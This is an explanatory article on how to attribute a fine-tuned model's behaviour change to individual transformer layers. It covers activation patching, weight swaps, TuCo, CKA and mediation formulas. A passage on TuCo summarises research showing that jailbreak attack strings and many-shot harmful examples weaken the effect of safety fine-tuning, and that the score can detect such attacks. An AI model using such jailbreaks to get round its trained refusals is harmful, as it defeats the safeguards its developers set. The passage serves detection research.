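# Separating the direct and mediated contributions of each layer to a fine-tuned change in behavior

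## What fine-tuning changes inside a layered model

Fine-tuning adapts a trained neural network, the base model, to a narrower purpose, such as solving mathematics problems or answering in a fixed format. Further training on new examples adjusts the base model's weights until its behavior changes, which produces the fine-tuned model. In a large language model, the weights are arranged in dozens of successive layers, and fine-tuning usually adjusts many of them at once. Layer attribution is the attempt to work out how much each layer contributed to the new behavior. This is difficult because each layer computes on the output of the layers before it, so a change in an early layer affects every layer after it.

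### Layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of some thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through its layers in order. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that much later work relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads the stream, computes a new vector from it, and adds that vector back in. The added vector is the layer's write:

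h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1); w_l)

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l, w_l is the layer's weights, and f_l(h_(l-1); w_l) is its write, meaning what the layer adds to the stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The MLP block reads the stream after the attention block has added to it, and the layer's write is the sum of the two blocks' additions.

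If we apply the formula from the first layer to the last, the final residual stream is the token's starting vector plus every layer's write. As Elhage and colleagues note, information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, for instance by writing its negative. The formula omits layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend this omission in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, arguing that for a fixed input, normalization comes close to an ordinary linear step with one scaling factor. That factor can differ between two models on the same input, so the simplification is slightly less safe when comparing models.

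After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probability of each possible next token. Adding the same number to every logit does not change these probabilities, so a study of one behavior usually tracks the difference between two logits. This difference, called the margin, is the logit of the token that the fine-tuned behavior favors minus the logit of a comparison token. At a margin of 0 the two tokens are equally likely, and at a margin of 3 the favored token is about 20 times as likely, because e³ is about 20.

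### A fine-tune that teaches a format

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer problems in whichever of four forms the prompt requested: plain text, JSON, XML, or the answer reversed. Each run used 1,928 training examples, and the fine-tuned models used the requested form at least 99.8% of the time on held-out problems.

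Much of this behavior is visible in the first token of the response. If the prompt requests JSON, the favored token is something like an opening brace. Zhou compared it with whichever other token the base model ranked highest on a prompt with no format request. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, instead compared the correct label with the highest-scoring wrong one, and for longer outputs they summed such differences over all the tokens of the reference answer. Because a margin can grow merely because the comparison token's logit fell, Zhou repeated the analysis with the favored token's logit alone.

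The weight change of a layer is its fine-tuned weights minus its base weights. In full fine-tuning this is a dense set of numbers as large as the layer itself. Zhou used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) writes as

W = W_0 + (α/r) B A

W_0 is a weight matrix of the base model and stays fixed during training. Training adjusts only B and A, two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W_0. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W_0 is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, B and A together have about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W_0. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the base model.

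In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), rank-16 LoRA adapters for several models had only 0.9 to 1.9% as many parameters as the models they modified. The updates were uneven across layers, with a quarter of the layers accounting for 38 to 61% of the squared size. LoRA is practical for layer attribution because it keeps the weight change separate from the original weights, so an experimenter can switch the change off in one layer and leave it on in the others.

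### Why the two models line up

The base and fine-tuned models have the same number of layers and the same matrix shapes, but that alone would not make layer 12 of one comparable with layer 12 of the other. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating it, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Two models trained from separate random starts could therefore hold the same information in unrelated directions.

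A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base, so its internal states start in the same coordinates, but training can change them. Zhou tested for this in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models by fitting the best rotation between each pair's internal states, then measuring how far late layers depend on early ones with and without the rotation. This dependence averaged 1.609 logits before the rotation and 1.615 after, so for these pairs, at least, a global rotation of the coordinates is not a serious worry.

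Comparisons also run both models over identical tokens and read the result at a chosen position. If each model generated its own text, the texts would soon differ, and this would add to the differences in their activations (the vectors inside the network). If fine-tuning did not change the token embeddings, both runs start from the same h_0, and every later difference comes from the weights.

### The propagation problem

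Suppose that the JSON fine-tune had altered layer 5 and no other layer. Up to layer 4 the two models are identical. From layer 5 on their residual streams differ, so layer 20 receives a different input. With a prime for the fine-tuned model, the change in layer 20's write is

f_20(h'_19; w_20) − f_20(h_19; w_20)

With the weights w_20 held fixed, layer 20 generally produces different outputs for its inputs before and after fine-tuning, h_19 and h'_19. For example, a neuron with an activation threshold may be off for h_19 and on for h'_19. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 5 write a mark wherever the prompt requests JSON. Layer 20 was already able to copy such marks to the last token position, and the MLP blocks after it turn the mark into a higher logit for the opening brace.

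A map of where activations differ would show no difference through layer 4 and a difference at every layer from 5 to the end. The difference might well be largest near the end, where the stream holds the original change plus every later layer's reaction to it. Someone reading that map would conclude that the model learned the format late, although training changed only layer 5. The propagation problem is that activations can also differ at layers where training did not put the behavior. A layer can appear on the map without reacting to the change. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes how a signal that one component adds to the residual stream passes to all the layers downstream, so the stream can differ after a layer whose own write is the same in both models.

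In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train only a small, selected set of adapter entries. Their selection methods placed 70 to 98% of these entries in the first five layers. They then applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and compared the 25 top-ranked tokens with those of the base model. The two models differed most in the later layers. This is unusually direct evidence that changes to early layers show up in later ones, because the experimenters knew where most of the trainable entries were. However, some of the entries were in deeper layers, and the logit lens works poorly on early layers because it applies a matrix meant for the last one, which could exaggerate the contrast between early and late layers.

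The pattern is harder to interpret when training changes every layer. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2, the similarity between the two versions' representations, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry, stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and then fell to about 0.94 at the last. Changes accumulating from earlier layers would produce this curve, but so would learning concentrated in the late layers. A separate measurement on the 13-billion-parameter model found that the weights changed most in the final layers.

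Even so, training only the final layers worked poorly. Zhao and colleagues put LoRA adapters in one segment of layers at a time and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adapters in a single middle segment reached 37.5%, against 28% for adapters in every layer. In the smallest model, adapters in only the top fifth of layers scored 13.5%, against 19% for adapters in every layer. Training a segment alone tests what it can learn by itself, which doesn't measure its contribution to the original fine-tune. The results still weaken the inference that the layers that change most matter most.

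Across four models and six datasets, Li and colleagues similarly found only a weak relationship between how much a layer's attention patterns changed and how causally important the layer was. The layers that changed most were often not the most important. However, their importance score measures what the fine-tuned model uses to perform the task, so a component can score highly even if the base model already had it and training did not change it.

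Repeating the measurement does not show whether a layer created a difference or inherited it. In the worked case in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), the base and fine-tuned models diverged most at layer 22, the third from last. The pattern of divergence across layers was nearly the same (a correlation of 0.99) when the prompts were paraphrased, and again across three training runs. The paper still classes this evidence as correlational and layer 22 as only a candidate. That seems right, because a difference that a layer inherits can be just as reproducible as one that its own new weights create.

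### What depends on the answer

Attributing a behavior to the wrong layer can make a repair fail. An engineer might try to remove the JSON habit by restoring layer 20's base weights, because that layer's activations changed so much. This would do nothing, since layer 20 already has its base weights. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) argues more generally that anyone deciding where to edit, monitor or retrain a specialized model needs a causal map of the paths through the model that produce its extra behavior.

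Model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one base model, raises the same issue because whoever does the merging must decide which parts to take from each version. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used causal scores for individual components to guide that decision and got the best average performance among the methods they compared. Knowing which layers introduced a change also helps auditors narrow their search for unwanted behavior. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that it is often unclear exactly what a fine-tune changed, and that an unwanted behavior may appear only in rare contexts that nobody thought to test.

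Even a correct attribution is a limited guide to how to intervene. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that whole layers are too coarse to match the network's real divisions. Barez and colleagues add that finding a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee that intervening there will control the behavior.

### Two basic operations

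Experimenters go beyond mapping differences by intervening on the model, and nearly every method of layer attribution builds on one of two interventions. One of them, activation patching, replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run. It ordinarily uses two prompts and a single model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in," which the model completes with "Paris" and "Rome." The first pass runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its activations. The second runs the Colosseum prompt without intervention. The third runs the Colosseum prompt again but inserts the stored activation at one layer and one token position. If the answer moves toward "Paris," the inserted activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context. Activation patching applies causal mediation analysis,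 a statistical framework for separating the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate quantity from the part that does not.

To study a fine-tuned model with activation patching, the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and copies an activation between the original and fine-tuned models. The copied activation includes the contributions of all earlier layers. Sun and colleagues stress that a component can therefore look critical by gathering or amplifying upstream signals, even if the capability is not in its own weights.

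In a weight swap, the experimenter instead runs one model with the weights of chosen layers taken from the other, on the same input, so that all activations are computed with those weights. This is a hybrid run. The chosen layers can be a block or a single layer. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech-recognition models, swaps blocks. It takes the first n layers from one checkpoint and the rest from the other, in both directions, for each n up to the full depth of 28 or 36 layers. *Frames2LoRA* (2026) describes switching off the adapter in one layer at a time, which returns that layer to its base weights, in a model that answers questions about video. Removing the adapter barely changed the score in some early layers with large weight changes, while several later layers mattered more. The size of a layer's weight change, like the size of its activation change, is therefore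 not a reliable guide to its effect on behavior.

In the imaginary JSON model, the two operations give different results for layer 20. Giving the base model the fine-tuned weights of layer 20 changes nothing, because the weights are identical. Copying layer 20's write from the fine-tuned model into the base model carries the mark to the last token position and raises the logit of the brace. Both results are correct, and "the contribution of layer 20" could mean either the effect of the change in its weights, which the swap measures, or what passes through it, which the patch measures.

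## Stating which effect of a layer is to be measured

Layer 20 of the imaginary JSON model had two defensible scores, zero for its weight change and a large one for what passed through it. To measure "the contribution of layer l", an experimenter has to choose a source, a route and a reference state. The source is what changed the layer's write, which can be training's change to its weights or a change in its input. The route is how the changed write moves the margin, either directly or by altering what later layers do. The reference state matters because the same weight change can have different effects in the base and fine-tuned models.

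### A model with two layers

These choices matter even in a model small enough to solve by hand. Let the residual stream be a single number that starts at 1. Layer 1 adds a weight u to it, and layer 2 adds v times whatever it receives. The output, which stands in for the margin, is

(1 + u) + v(1 + u) = (1 + u)(1 + v)

The base model has u = 1 and v = 0.5. Fine-tuning changes these to u = 2 and v = 1. Combining old and new weights gives four outputs:

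| | Layer 2 base | Layer 2 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 base | 3 | 4 |
| Layer 1 fine-tuned | 4.5 | 6 |

The total effect is 6 − 3 = 3. The outputs 4.5 and 4 come from hybrid runs in which only one layer has its new weights. Changing only layer 1 adds 1.5 and changing only layer 2 adds 1, for a sum of 2.5. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both layers change, so it is an interaction.

### Source: new weights or changed input

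For any one layer, let f_B be the function it computes with its base weights and f_F the function it computes with its fine-tuned weights. Let h_B and h_F be the residual streams that reach it in the two models, at all token positions. The change in its write is f_F(h_F) − f_B(h_B). Weights and input both differ between these two terms, so the difference alone cannot tell them apart. Two more evaluations of the layer can: f_F(h_B), with new weights on the old input, and f_B(h_F), with old weights on the new input. They give three quantities:

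own-weight part = f_F(h_B) − f_B(h_B)

inherited part = f_B(h_F) − f_B(h_B)

interaction = f_F(h_F) − f_F(h_B) − f_B(h_F) + f_B(h_B)

If we add the three lines, everything cancels except f_F(h_F) − f_B(h_B), so the split is exact for any layer, however nonlinear. The interaction is nonzero when the change in input affects the layer's output differently under the new weights than under the old ones.

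In the example, layer 2 writes 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the base model and 1 × 3 = 3 in the fine-tuned model, a change of 2. Its own-weight part is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, its inherited part is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the interaction is the remaining 0.5. Layer 1 receives the same input in both models, so its change of 1 comes entirely from its own weights. Layer 2 ranks first by change in write (2 versus 1), but layer 1 ranks first by the effect of each layer's new weights on the base model's output (1.5 versus 1).

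The same problem arises outside neural networks. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, consider a person whose credit score rises within a year. The lender may have installed a new scoring model, or the person may have become richer. Their analysis uses the same four evaluations, of which two happened (old model on old data, new model on new data) and two are counterfactual. They also require that a cause that did not change receive no credit. A distance between activations does not meet this requirement, but the own-weight part does, because it is zero for a layer with unchanged weights. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, draw a related distinction in general causal networks between the information a node adds and the information it obtains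 from its ancestors.

The split between own-weight and inherited parts depends on the size of the unit. Suppose training changed only the attention block of a layer. The MLP block in the same layer then receives a different input, so its output may change. If the unit is the whole layer, this change in output belongs to the layer's own-weight part. If the two blocks are separate units, it belongs to the MLP block's inherited part. Researchers should therefore specify the unit before reporting any numbers.

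### Route: directly to the output or through later layers

The final residual stream is a sum of writes, so each write has a direct path to the logits. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) uses this to score attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. It holds the scale of the final normalization fixed at its value from the full run, which splits the logits exactly into one term per component. On one prompt template, some components taken alone were more than 70% accurate although the full model did poorly. These scores cover only the direct path, and the paper notes that a component also contributes indirectly by affecting components in later layers.

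To see both routes, suppose that layer l's write changes by Δ while all later weights stay fixed. The final residual stream then changes by

Δ + Σ_(k>l) [f_k(h_(k-1) + δ_(k-1)) − f_k(h_(k-1))]

Here δ_(k-1) is the difference accumulated in the stream before layer k. The standalone Δ term is the direct effect of layer l, and the sum is its effect through later layers. The sum can have the opposite sign to the direct effect, for instance if a later layer erases part of what layer l wrote. For the last layer, the sum is empty and only the direct effect remains.

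Each term in the sum has the same weights and a changed input, which is also the form of the inherited part. One quantity thus appears in two accounts: layer 2 inherits it, and layer 1 causes it through layer 2. Adding layer 1's full effect (1.5) to layer 2's full change in write (2) gives 3.5, although the total effect is only 3, because the sum counts the inherited 0.5 twice. A breakdown that counts everything once is

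- 1 from layer 1's new weight, directly;
- 0.5 from layer 1's new weight, through the old layer 2;
- 1 from layer 2's new weight, on the old input;
- 0.5 from the interaction of the two new weights.

In mediation analysis terms, the first two entries are a direct and an indirect effect of layer 1's weight change, with layer 2's write as the mediator.

Early layers have more indirect routes to the output because more layers follow them. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) measured how far predictions shifted under interventions on the attention and MLP components at each depth. A core of early layers mattered across tasks, while the importance of middle and late layers depended on the task. The paper notes that early changes can influence a longer stretch of computation. This explanation is plausible, but the score cannot confirm it because it combines direct and indirect effects.

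### Reference state: base or fine-tuned

The own-weight part above uses the base model's input, h_B. We could equally well use the fine-tuned model's input, which gives f_F(h_F) − f_B(h_F). For layer 2 this is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 instead of 1. The inherited part also has a second version, f_F(h_F) − f_F(h_B), which is 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 0.5. These two versions add up to 2.5, which is more than the actual change of 2, so the interaction of 0.5 is now subtracted instead of added.

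Economists have dealt with this ambiguity since the 1970s. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes how they divide a wage gap between two groups into three parts: differences in characteristics such as education, differences in the rate of pay for each characteristic, and an interaction. Layer 2 has this form, with its input as the characteristic and v as the rate of pay. When the analyst switches the reference group, the interaction keeps its size and changes its sign. Jann notes that Oaxaca called the choice of reference an "index number problem." More data will not settle the choice, because both decompositions are arithmetically correct.

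One response is to average the two versions. Budhathoki and colleagues do this with Shapley values, a rule for dividing up joint effects. For layer 2, this method assigns 1.25 to the weights and 0.75 to the input. These shares add up to 2 and do not depend on the order in which the weights and input are changed, but neither share is the effect of an actual intervention.

The reference state can also be mixed. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) includes a method that updates the mechanisms in causal order, so each change is measured with all earlier mechanisms new and all later ones old. In the example, this order takes the output from 3 to 4.5 to 6, which credits each layer with 1.5. Updating layer 2 first takes the output from 3 to 4 to 6, which credits layer 2 with 1 and layer 1 with 2. Anyone reporting a sequential attribution therefore has to state the order.

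How much the reference state matters is an empirical question. Zhou found that the late stack of OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, raised the margin by more than three logits even when it received the base model's upstream state.

### Which question needs which quantity

The purpose of an attribution usually determines which effect to measure. Someone who wants to know what training put into a layer needs an effect of that layer's weights, since inherited change comes from other layers. The base model is the natural reference for measuring what a layer's new weights can do by themselves, for example before copying that layer's update into another model. Someone deciding which layer to revert needs the fine-tuned model as the reference, because the other layers will keep their new weights.

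An activation edit that resets a layer's write to its base value while the model runs removes the own-weight part, the inherited part and the interaction together. In the example, resetting layer 2's write from 3 to 1 lowers the output from 6 to 4. Reverting layer 2's weight lowers the output only to 4.5, because the base weight still receives the changed input.

| Practical question | Quantity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
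|---|---|---|---|
| What do the new weights do by themselves? | Gain from updating one layer of the base model | 1.5 | 1 |
| What would reverting the weights undo? | Loss from reverting one layer of the fine-tuned model | 2 | 1.5 |
| What would resetting the write undo? | Loss from restoring one base write in the fine-tuned model | 2 | 2 |
| Where does the computation look different? | Change in write | 1 | 2 |

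Layer 1 has the larger figure in two rows, the layers tie in another, and layer 2 has the larger figure in the last. Each figure correctly answers the question in its own row, but using it to answer the question in another row would be an error. The gains in the top row add up to 2.5 and the losses from reverting weights add up to 3.5, but the total effect is 3. The sums differ from the total because updating one layer at a time leaves out the interaction between the layers, while reverting one layer at a time counts it twice.

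### TuCo, a measure at the fine-tuned state

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, turned the own-weight part into a score for individual prompts. Their method runs the fine-tuned model and, at each layer, also applies the base version of that layer to the same incoming stream. This gives a pre-training component (PTC) and a fine-tuning component (FTC):

PTC_l = f_B(h_F)

FTC_l = f_F(h_F) − f_B(h_F)

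FTC is thus the own-weight part at the fine-tuned model's state. The two components add up to the layer's actual write, so the final residual stream equals the starting vector plus the sum of all PTC_l and the sum of all FTC_l. TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, compares the sizes of the two sums at the last token of the prompt:

TuCo = ‖Σ FTC_l‖ / (‖Σ PTC_l‖ + ‖Σ FTC_l‖)

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score lies between 0 and 1 and takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

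In the two-layer example, FTC is 1 for layer 1 and 1.5 for layer 2, for a sum of 2.5. PTC is also 1 and 1.5, so TuCo is 0.5. The outputs of the two models differ by 3, however, and FTC accounts for only 2.5 of that. The missing 0.5 is what layer 2's old weight does with its changed input, and TuCo counts it as pre-training. In general,

final difference between the models = Σ FTC_l + Σ [f_B(h_F) − f_B(h_B)]

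where the second sum is the inherited parts of all layers. Nuti and colleagues cover this sum with a worst-case bound. They prove that the two final states can differ by at most

L · M · (1 + B)^L · β/(1 − β)

L is the number of layers, M is the largest write a base layer can make, and B limits how strongly a base layer's write responds to a change in its input. β is the largest TuCo ratio at any depth, computed over all tokens. The factor (1 + B)^L accounts for base layers repeatedly amplifying a difference. With 32 layers and B = 1, this factor exceeds 4 billion, so although the bound guarantees identical outputs when the FTC is zero, it only weakly limits the difference between outputs when the FTC is small but nonzero.

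To test whether FTC affects behavior, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α in every layer and passed the altered stream on to later layers. Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the base model. They tried seven values from 0.75 to 1.25 on nine open models of up to 13 billion parameters, using 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about traits and opinions. They chose α on part of each set and tested it on the rest. Choosing α to strengthen a trait raised agreement by an average of 1.55 to 5.18 percentage points, depending on the model, and choosing it to weaken the trait lowered agreement by 2.80 to 25.24 points. This is causal evidence that the new weights' contributions together affect behavior, but it does not show which layers are responsible, because every layer received the same factor.

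They also checked whether the score is higher for the kind of text that fine-tuning targets. They measured this with AUC, here the probability that a random chat prompt scores higher than a random excerpt of web text. The AUC was at least 0.89 in eight of the nine models and 0.63 in the ninth, Zephyr Gemma.

The main application was to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Adding an optimized attack string to a harmful request lowered TuCo, with AUCs of 0.78 to 1.0 in four models and 0.65 in a fifth. TuCo also fell in several models as a prompt included more examples of harmful answers. English requests scored higher than Malayalam or Swahili translations in all seven models tested, but in Gemma 7B the Japanese translations mostly scored lower than the Malayalam and Swahili ones (AUC 0.12).

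Successful jailbreaks had lower TuCo scores than other prompts, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.94 in four of six models. The AUC was 0.66 in Vicuna 13B and 0.51 in Llama 3 8B, where only 0.24% of the prompts succeeded. Nuti and colleagues infer that these attacks weaken the effect of fine-tuning. The scores fit this, but TuCo is a ratio, so it can also fall when the pre-training component grows.

Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, intervened on FTC to test whether switching prompts after fine-tuning improves recognition of rare classes by reducing reliance on the new weights. They fine-tuned models that classify images on data with few examples of some classes. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, the models recognized 65.7% of rare-class images with the training prompt and an average of 71.7% with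 other prompts. TuCo was lower with the other prompts. When they scaled FTC down, the advantage of switching prompts shrank substantially, which supports this explanation.

TuCo can detect changes that a comparison of final states misses. Nuti and colleagues tabulate a case in which both base layers write the same vector h, while the fine-tuned layers write 2h and then nothing. Both models end at 2h, yet TuCo is 1/4. The new weights contribute h and then −2h, which sum to −h. The old second layer cancels this by writing an extra h in response to its doubled input.

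The score can also miss contributions. It adds the FTC vectors before measuring their size, so opposite contributions from two layers can cancel. It also counts only what the new weights write at the last token. In the imaginary JSON model, the new weights write only at the JSON request in the prompt, and old layers do the remaining computation. FTC at the last token is zero in every layer, so TuCo would be exactly 0 for a behavior that fine-tuning created. For layer attribution, the individual FTC_l at all token positions are more useful than the final ratio.

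### Why distances between representations mix the sources

A common alternative is to compare the residual streams of the two models after each layer. The difference after layer l is the sum of the changes in all writes up to that point:

h_(F,l) − h_(B,l) = Σ_(k≤l) [own-weight part + inherited part + interaction]_k

In the example, the difference is 1 after layer 1 and 3 after layer 2. Only 1 of that 3 is layer 2's own-weight part at the base state. Subtracting the difference after layer 1 leaves 2, which is layer 2's change in write. This change still includes the inherited 0.5 and the interaction.

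Many studies use centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this comparison. For each model, CKA builds a table K of the similarities between all pairs of inputs at a given layer, after subtracting the average representation. It then compares the two tables:

CKA = tr(K_B K_F) / √(tr(K_B²) · tr(K_F²))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a value of 1 means that the tables are identical except for overall scale. Because CKA subtracts the average, a fine-tune that added the same vector to every input's representation would leave CKA at 1, even if that vector completely changed the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the two models' average representations. This distance stayed below 1 through most layers, then passed 12 within the last five. The representations in both models also grew much larger near the end, which may explain part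 of the rise.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* used CKA to look for the layer responsible for a harmful change in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent situations, fine-tuning reduced the share of answers recommending urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. A control model trained the same way on correct advice scored 36.6%, not significantly different from the original model. Layer 22, the candidate described earlier, had the lowest CKA.

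The method needed adjustment for larger models. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, CKA was lowest at the last layer, which the paper calls uninformative because copying the base model's final state trivially reproduces its output. A few dimensions with very large values dominated the measure. After the experimenters rescaled every dimension to the same spread, the minimum in Llama moved to layer 13 of 32. In Qwen3-4B it moved to layer 15 of 36, but patching there produced some garbled answers, so they used layer 13 instead. In Qwen2.5-14B it stayed at the last layer, and they chose the third from last to match the small model. Because rescaling the dimensions can move the minimum this much, its location is weak evidence of where training put a behavior.

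The paper then tested layer 22 of the small model by activation patching. Copying the base model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at that layer raised the urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%, while the same operation at layer 3 gave 7.5%. The reverse copy, from the fine-tuned model into the base model, lowered the rate from 29.0% to 10.8%. The paper concludes that layer 22 is causally involved in the shift. The experiment shows that the state at layer 22 carries much of the behavior, but that state includes the output of all earlier layers. The patch at layer 22 could also work better than the one at layer 3 even if layer 22's own weights had barely changed, because it leaves only two layers of new weights to recreate the behavior, whereas the patch at layer 3 leaves 21. Testing layer 22's own weights would require swapping them between the two models.

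The size of a layer's weight change does not depend on the input, so it excludes differences inherited from earlier layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) compared it with gains in accuracy across many fine-tuned models. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers, around 60% of the way through the network, whereas distances between representations tend to peak near the end. This correlation across models does not measure a layer's effect in any single model.

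## Writing the question in mediation formulas

So far, we have described what each layer contributes by subtracting the two-layer model's four outputs (3, 4, 4.5 and 6) from one another. Causal mediation analysis, which activation patching applies, is the general theory of such subtractions. The treatment is the cause under study, the outcome is the result, and the mediator is the intermediate quantity. Researchers can use the theory's formulas to state exactly which effect of a layer an experiment measures. The formulas are more reliable than the names of the effects, because different authors use the same name for different effects.

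### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) uses the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug is the treatment, aspirin intake is the mediator, and recovery is the outcome.

A doctor whose patients will keep taking aspirin as they please needs to know the drug's total effect. Someone deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's effect at a fixed dose of aspirin. A manufacturer hoping to remove the side effect has the harder question of whether the drug would still work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

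Let a = 1 stand for treatment and a = 0 for no treatment. M(a) is the value the mediator takes under a, and Y(a, m) is the outcome when the treatment is a and the mediator is m. The manufacturer's question concerns a combination that no patient experiences, the drug together with the aspirin intake of an untreated patient. This is Y(1, M(0)), an example of a nested counterfactual. In general, Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome with the treatment at a and the mediator at the value it would have had under a'. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, credit Robins and Greenland (1992) with using this device to lay the foundations for splitting effects. The main definitions are

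total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

pure direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

total direct effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))

pure indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

total indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

A direct effect comes from changing the treatment while holding the mediator fixed, and an indirect effect comes from changing the mediator while holding the treatment fixed. The effect is "pure" if the fixed variable has its untreated value and "total" if it has its treated value. "Total" has a different meaning in "total effect", which includes the total direct effect as only one part.

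The controlled direct effect is defined with every patient taking the same dose of aspirin, and the pure direct effect with each patient taking the amount they would take if untreated. Howe, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*, note that the two are equal if the treatment and mediator do not interact. Pearl describes a patient for whom they differ, who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The pure direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at a suitable dose of aspirin is not zero.

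Indirect effects have no controlled version. Fixing aspirin intake blocks the route through aspirin, but, as Pearl points out, there is no variable we can fix to block the direct route. To isolate the indirect effect, we have to withhold the drug and give the patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so medical studies need strong assumptions to estimate the indirect effect, whereas an experimenter can run a network in both conditions.

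### Splitting the total effect

If we subtract Y(1, M(0)) from the total effect and add it back, we get two familiar terms:

total effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

= total indirect effect + pure direct effect

Doing the same with Y(0, M(1)) gives the pure indirect effect plus the total direct effect. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, point out that only these two pairings always add up to the total effect. Two pure effects generally do not, and neither do two total ones. What the pure effects leave out is the difference between the total and pure indirect effects:

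mediated interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

This gives the three-way decomposition:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

The mediated interaction is nonzero only if the treatment changes the mediator and also interacts with it. Each of the two-part splits assigns all of this interaction to either the direct or the indirect effect. Daniel and colleagues call the choice between the splits somewhat arbitrary in many contexts.

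Pearl expresses the same fact by reversing the treatment. He shows that the total effect equals the pure indirect effect of starting treatment minus the pure direct effect of stopping it. In a linear system, the direct effect of stopping treatment is the negative of the direct effect of starting it, so the direct and indirect effects of starting treatment add up to the total effect, which they need not do in a nonlinear system.

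The pure direct effect can itself contain an interaction, because the treatment may depend on a mediator that is present anyway. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition separates this part out. It needs a reference value of the mediator, m*, such as "no aspirin." In the form that Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, give it,

reference interaction = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] − [Y(1, m*) − Y(0, m*)]

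The second bracket is the controlled direct effect at m*, so

total effect = controlled direct effect + reference interaction + mediated interaction + pure indirect effect

To see the difference between the four components, imagine four patients who recover if they receive the drug and do not recover otherwise. With recovery counted as 1, the total effect is 1 for each of them. If m* is "no aspirin," each patient's effect consists of a single component:

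| When the patient takes aspirin | What makes the patient recover | Component equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The drug, with or without aspirin | Controlled direct effect |
| Every day, with or without the drug | Only the drug and aspirin together | Reference interaction |
| Only when the drug causes a headache | Only the drug and aspirin together | Mediated interaction |
| Only when the drug causes a headache | Aspirin, with or without the drug | Pure indirect effect |

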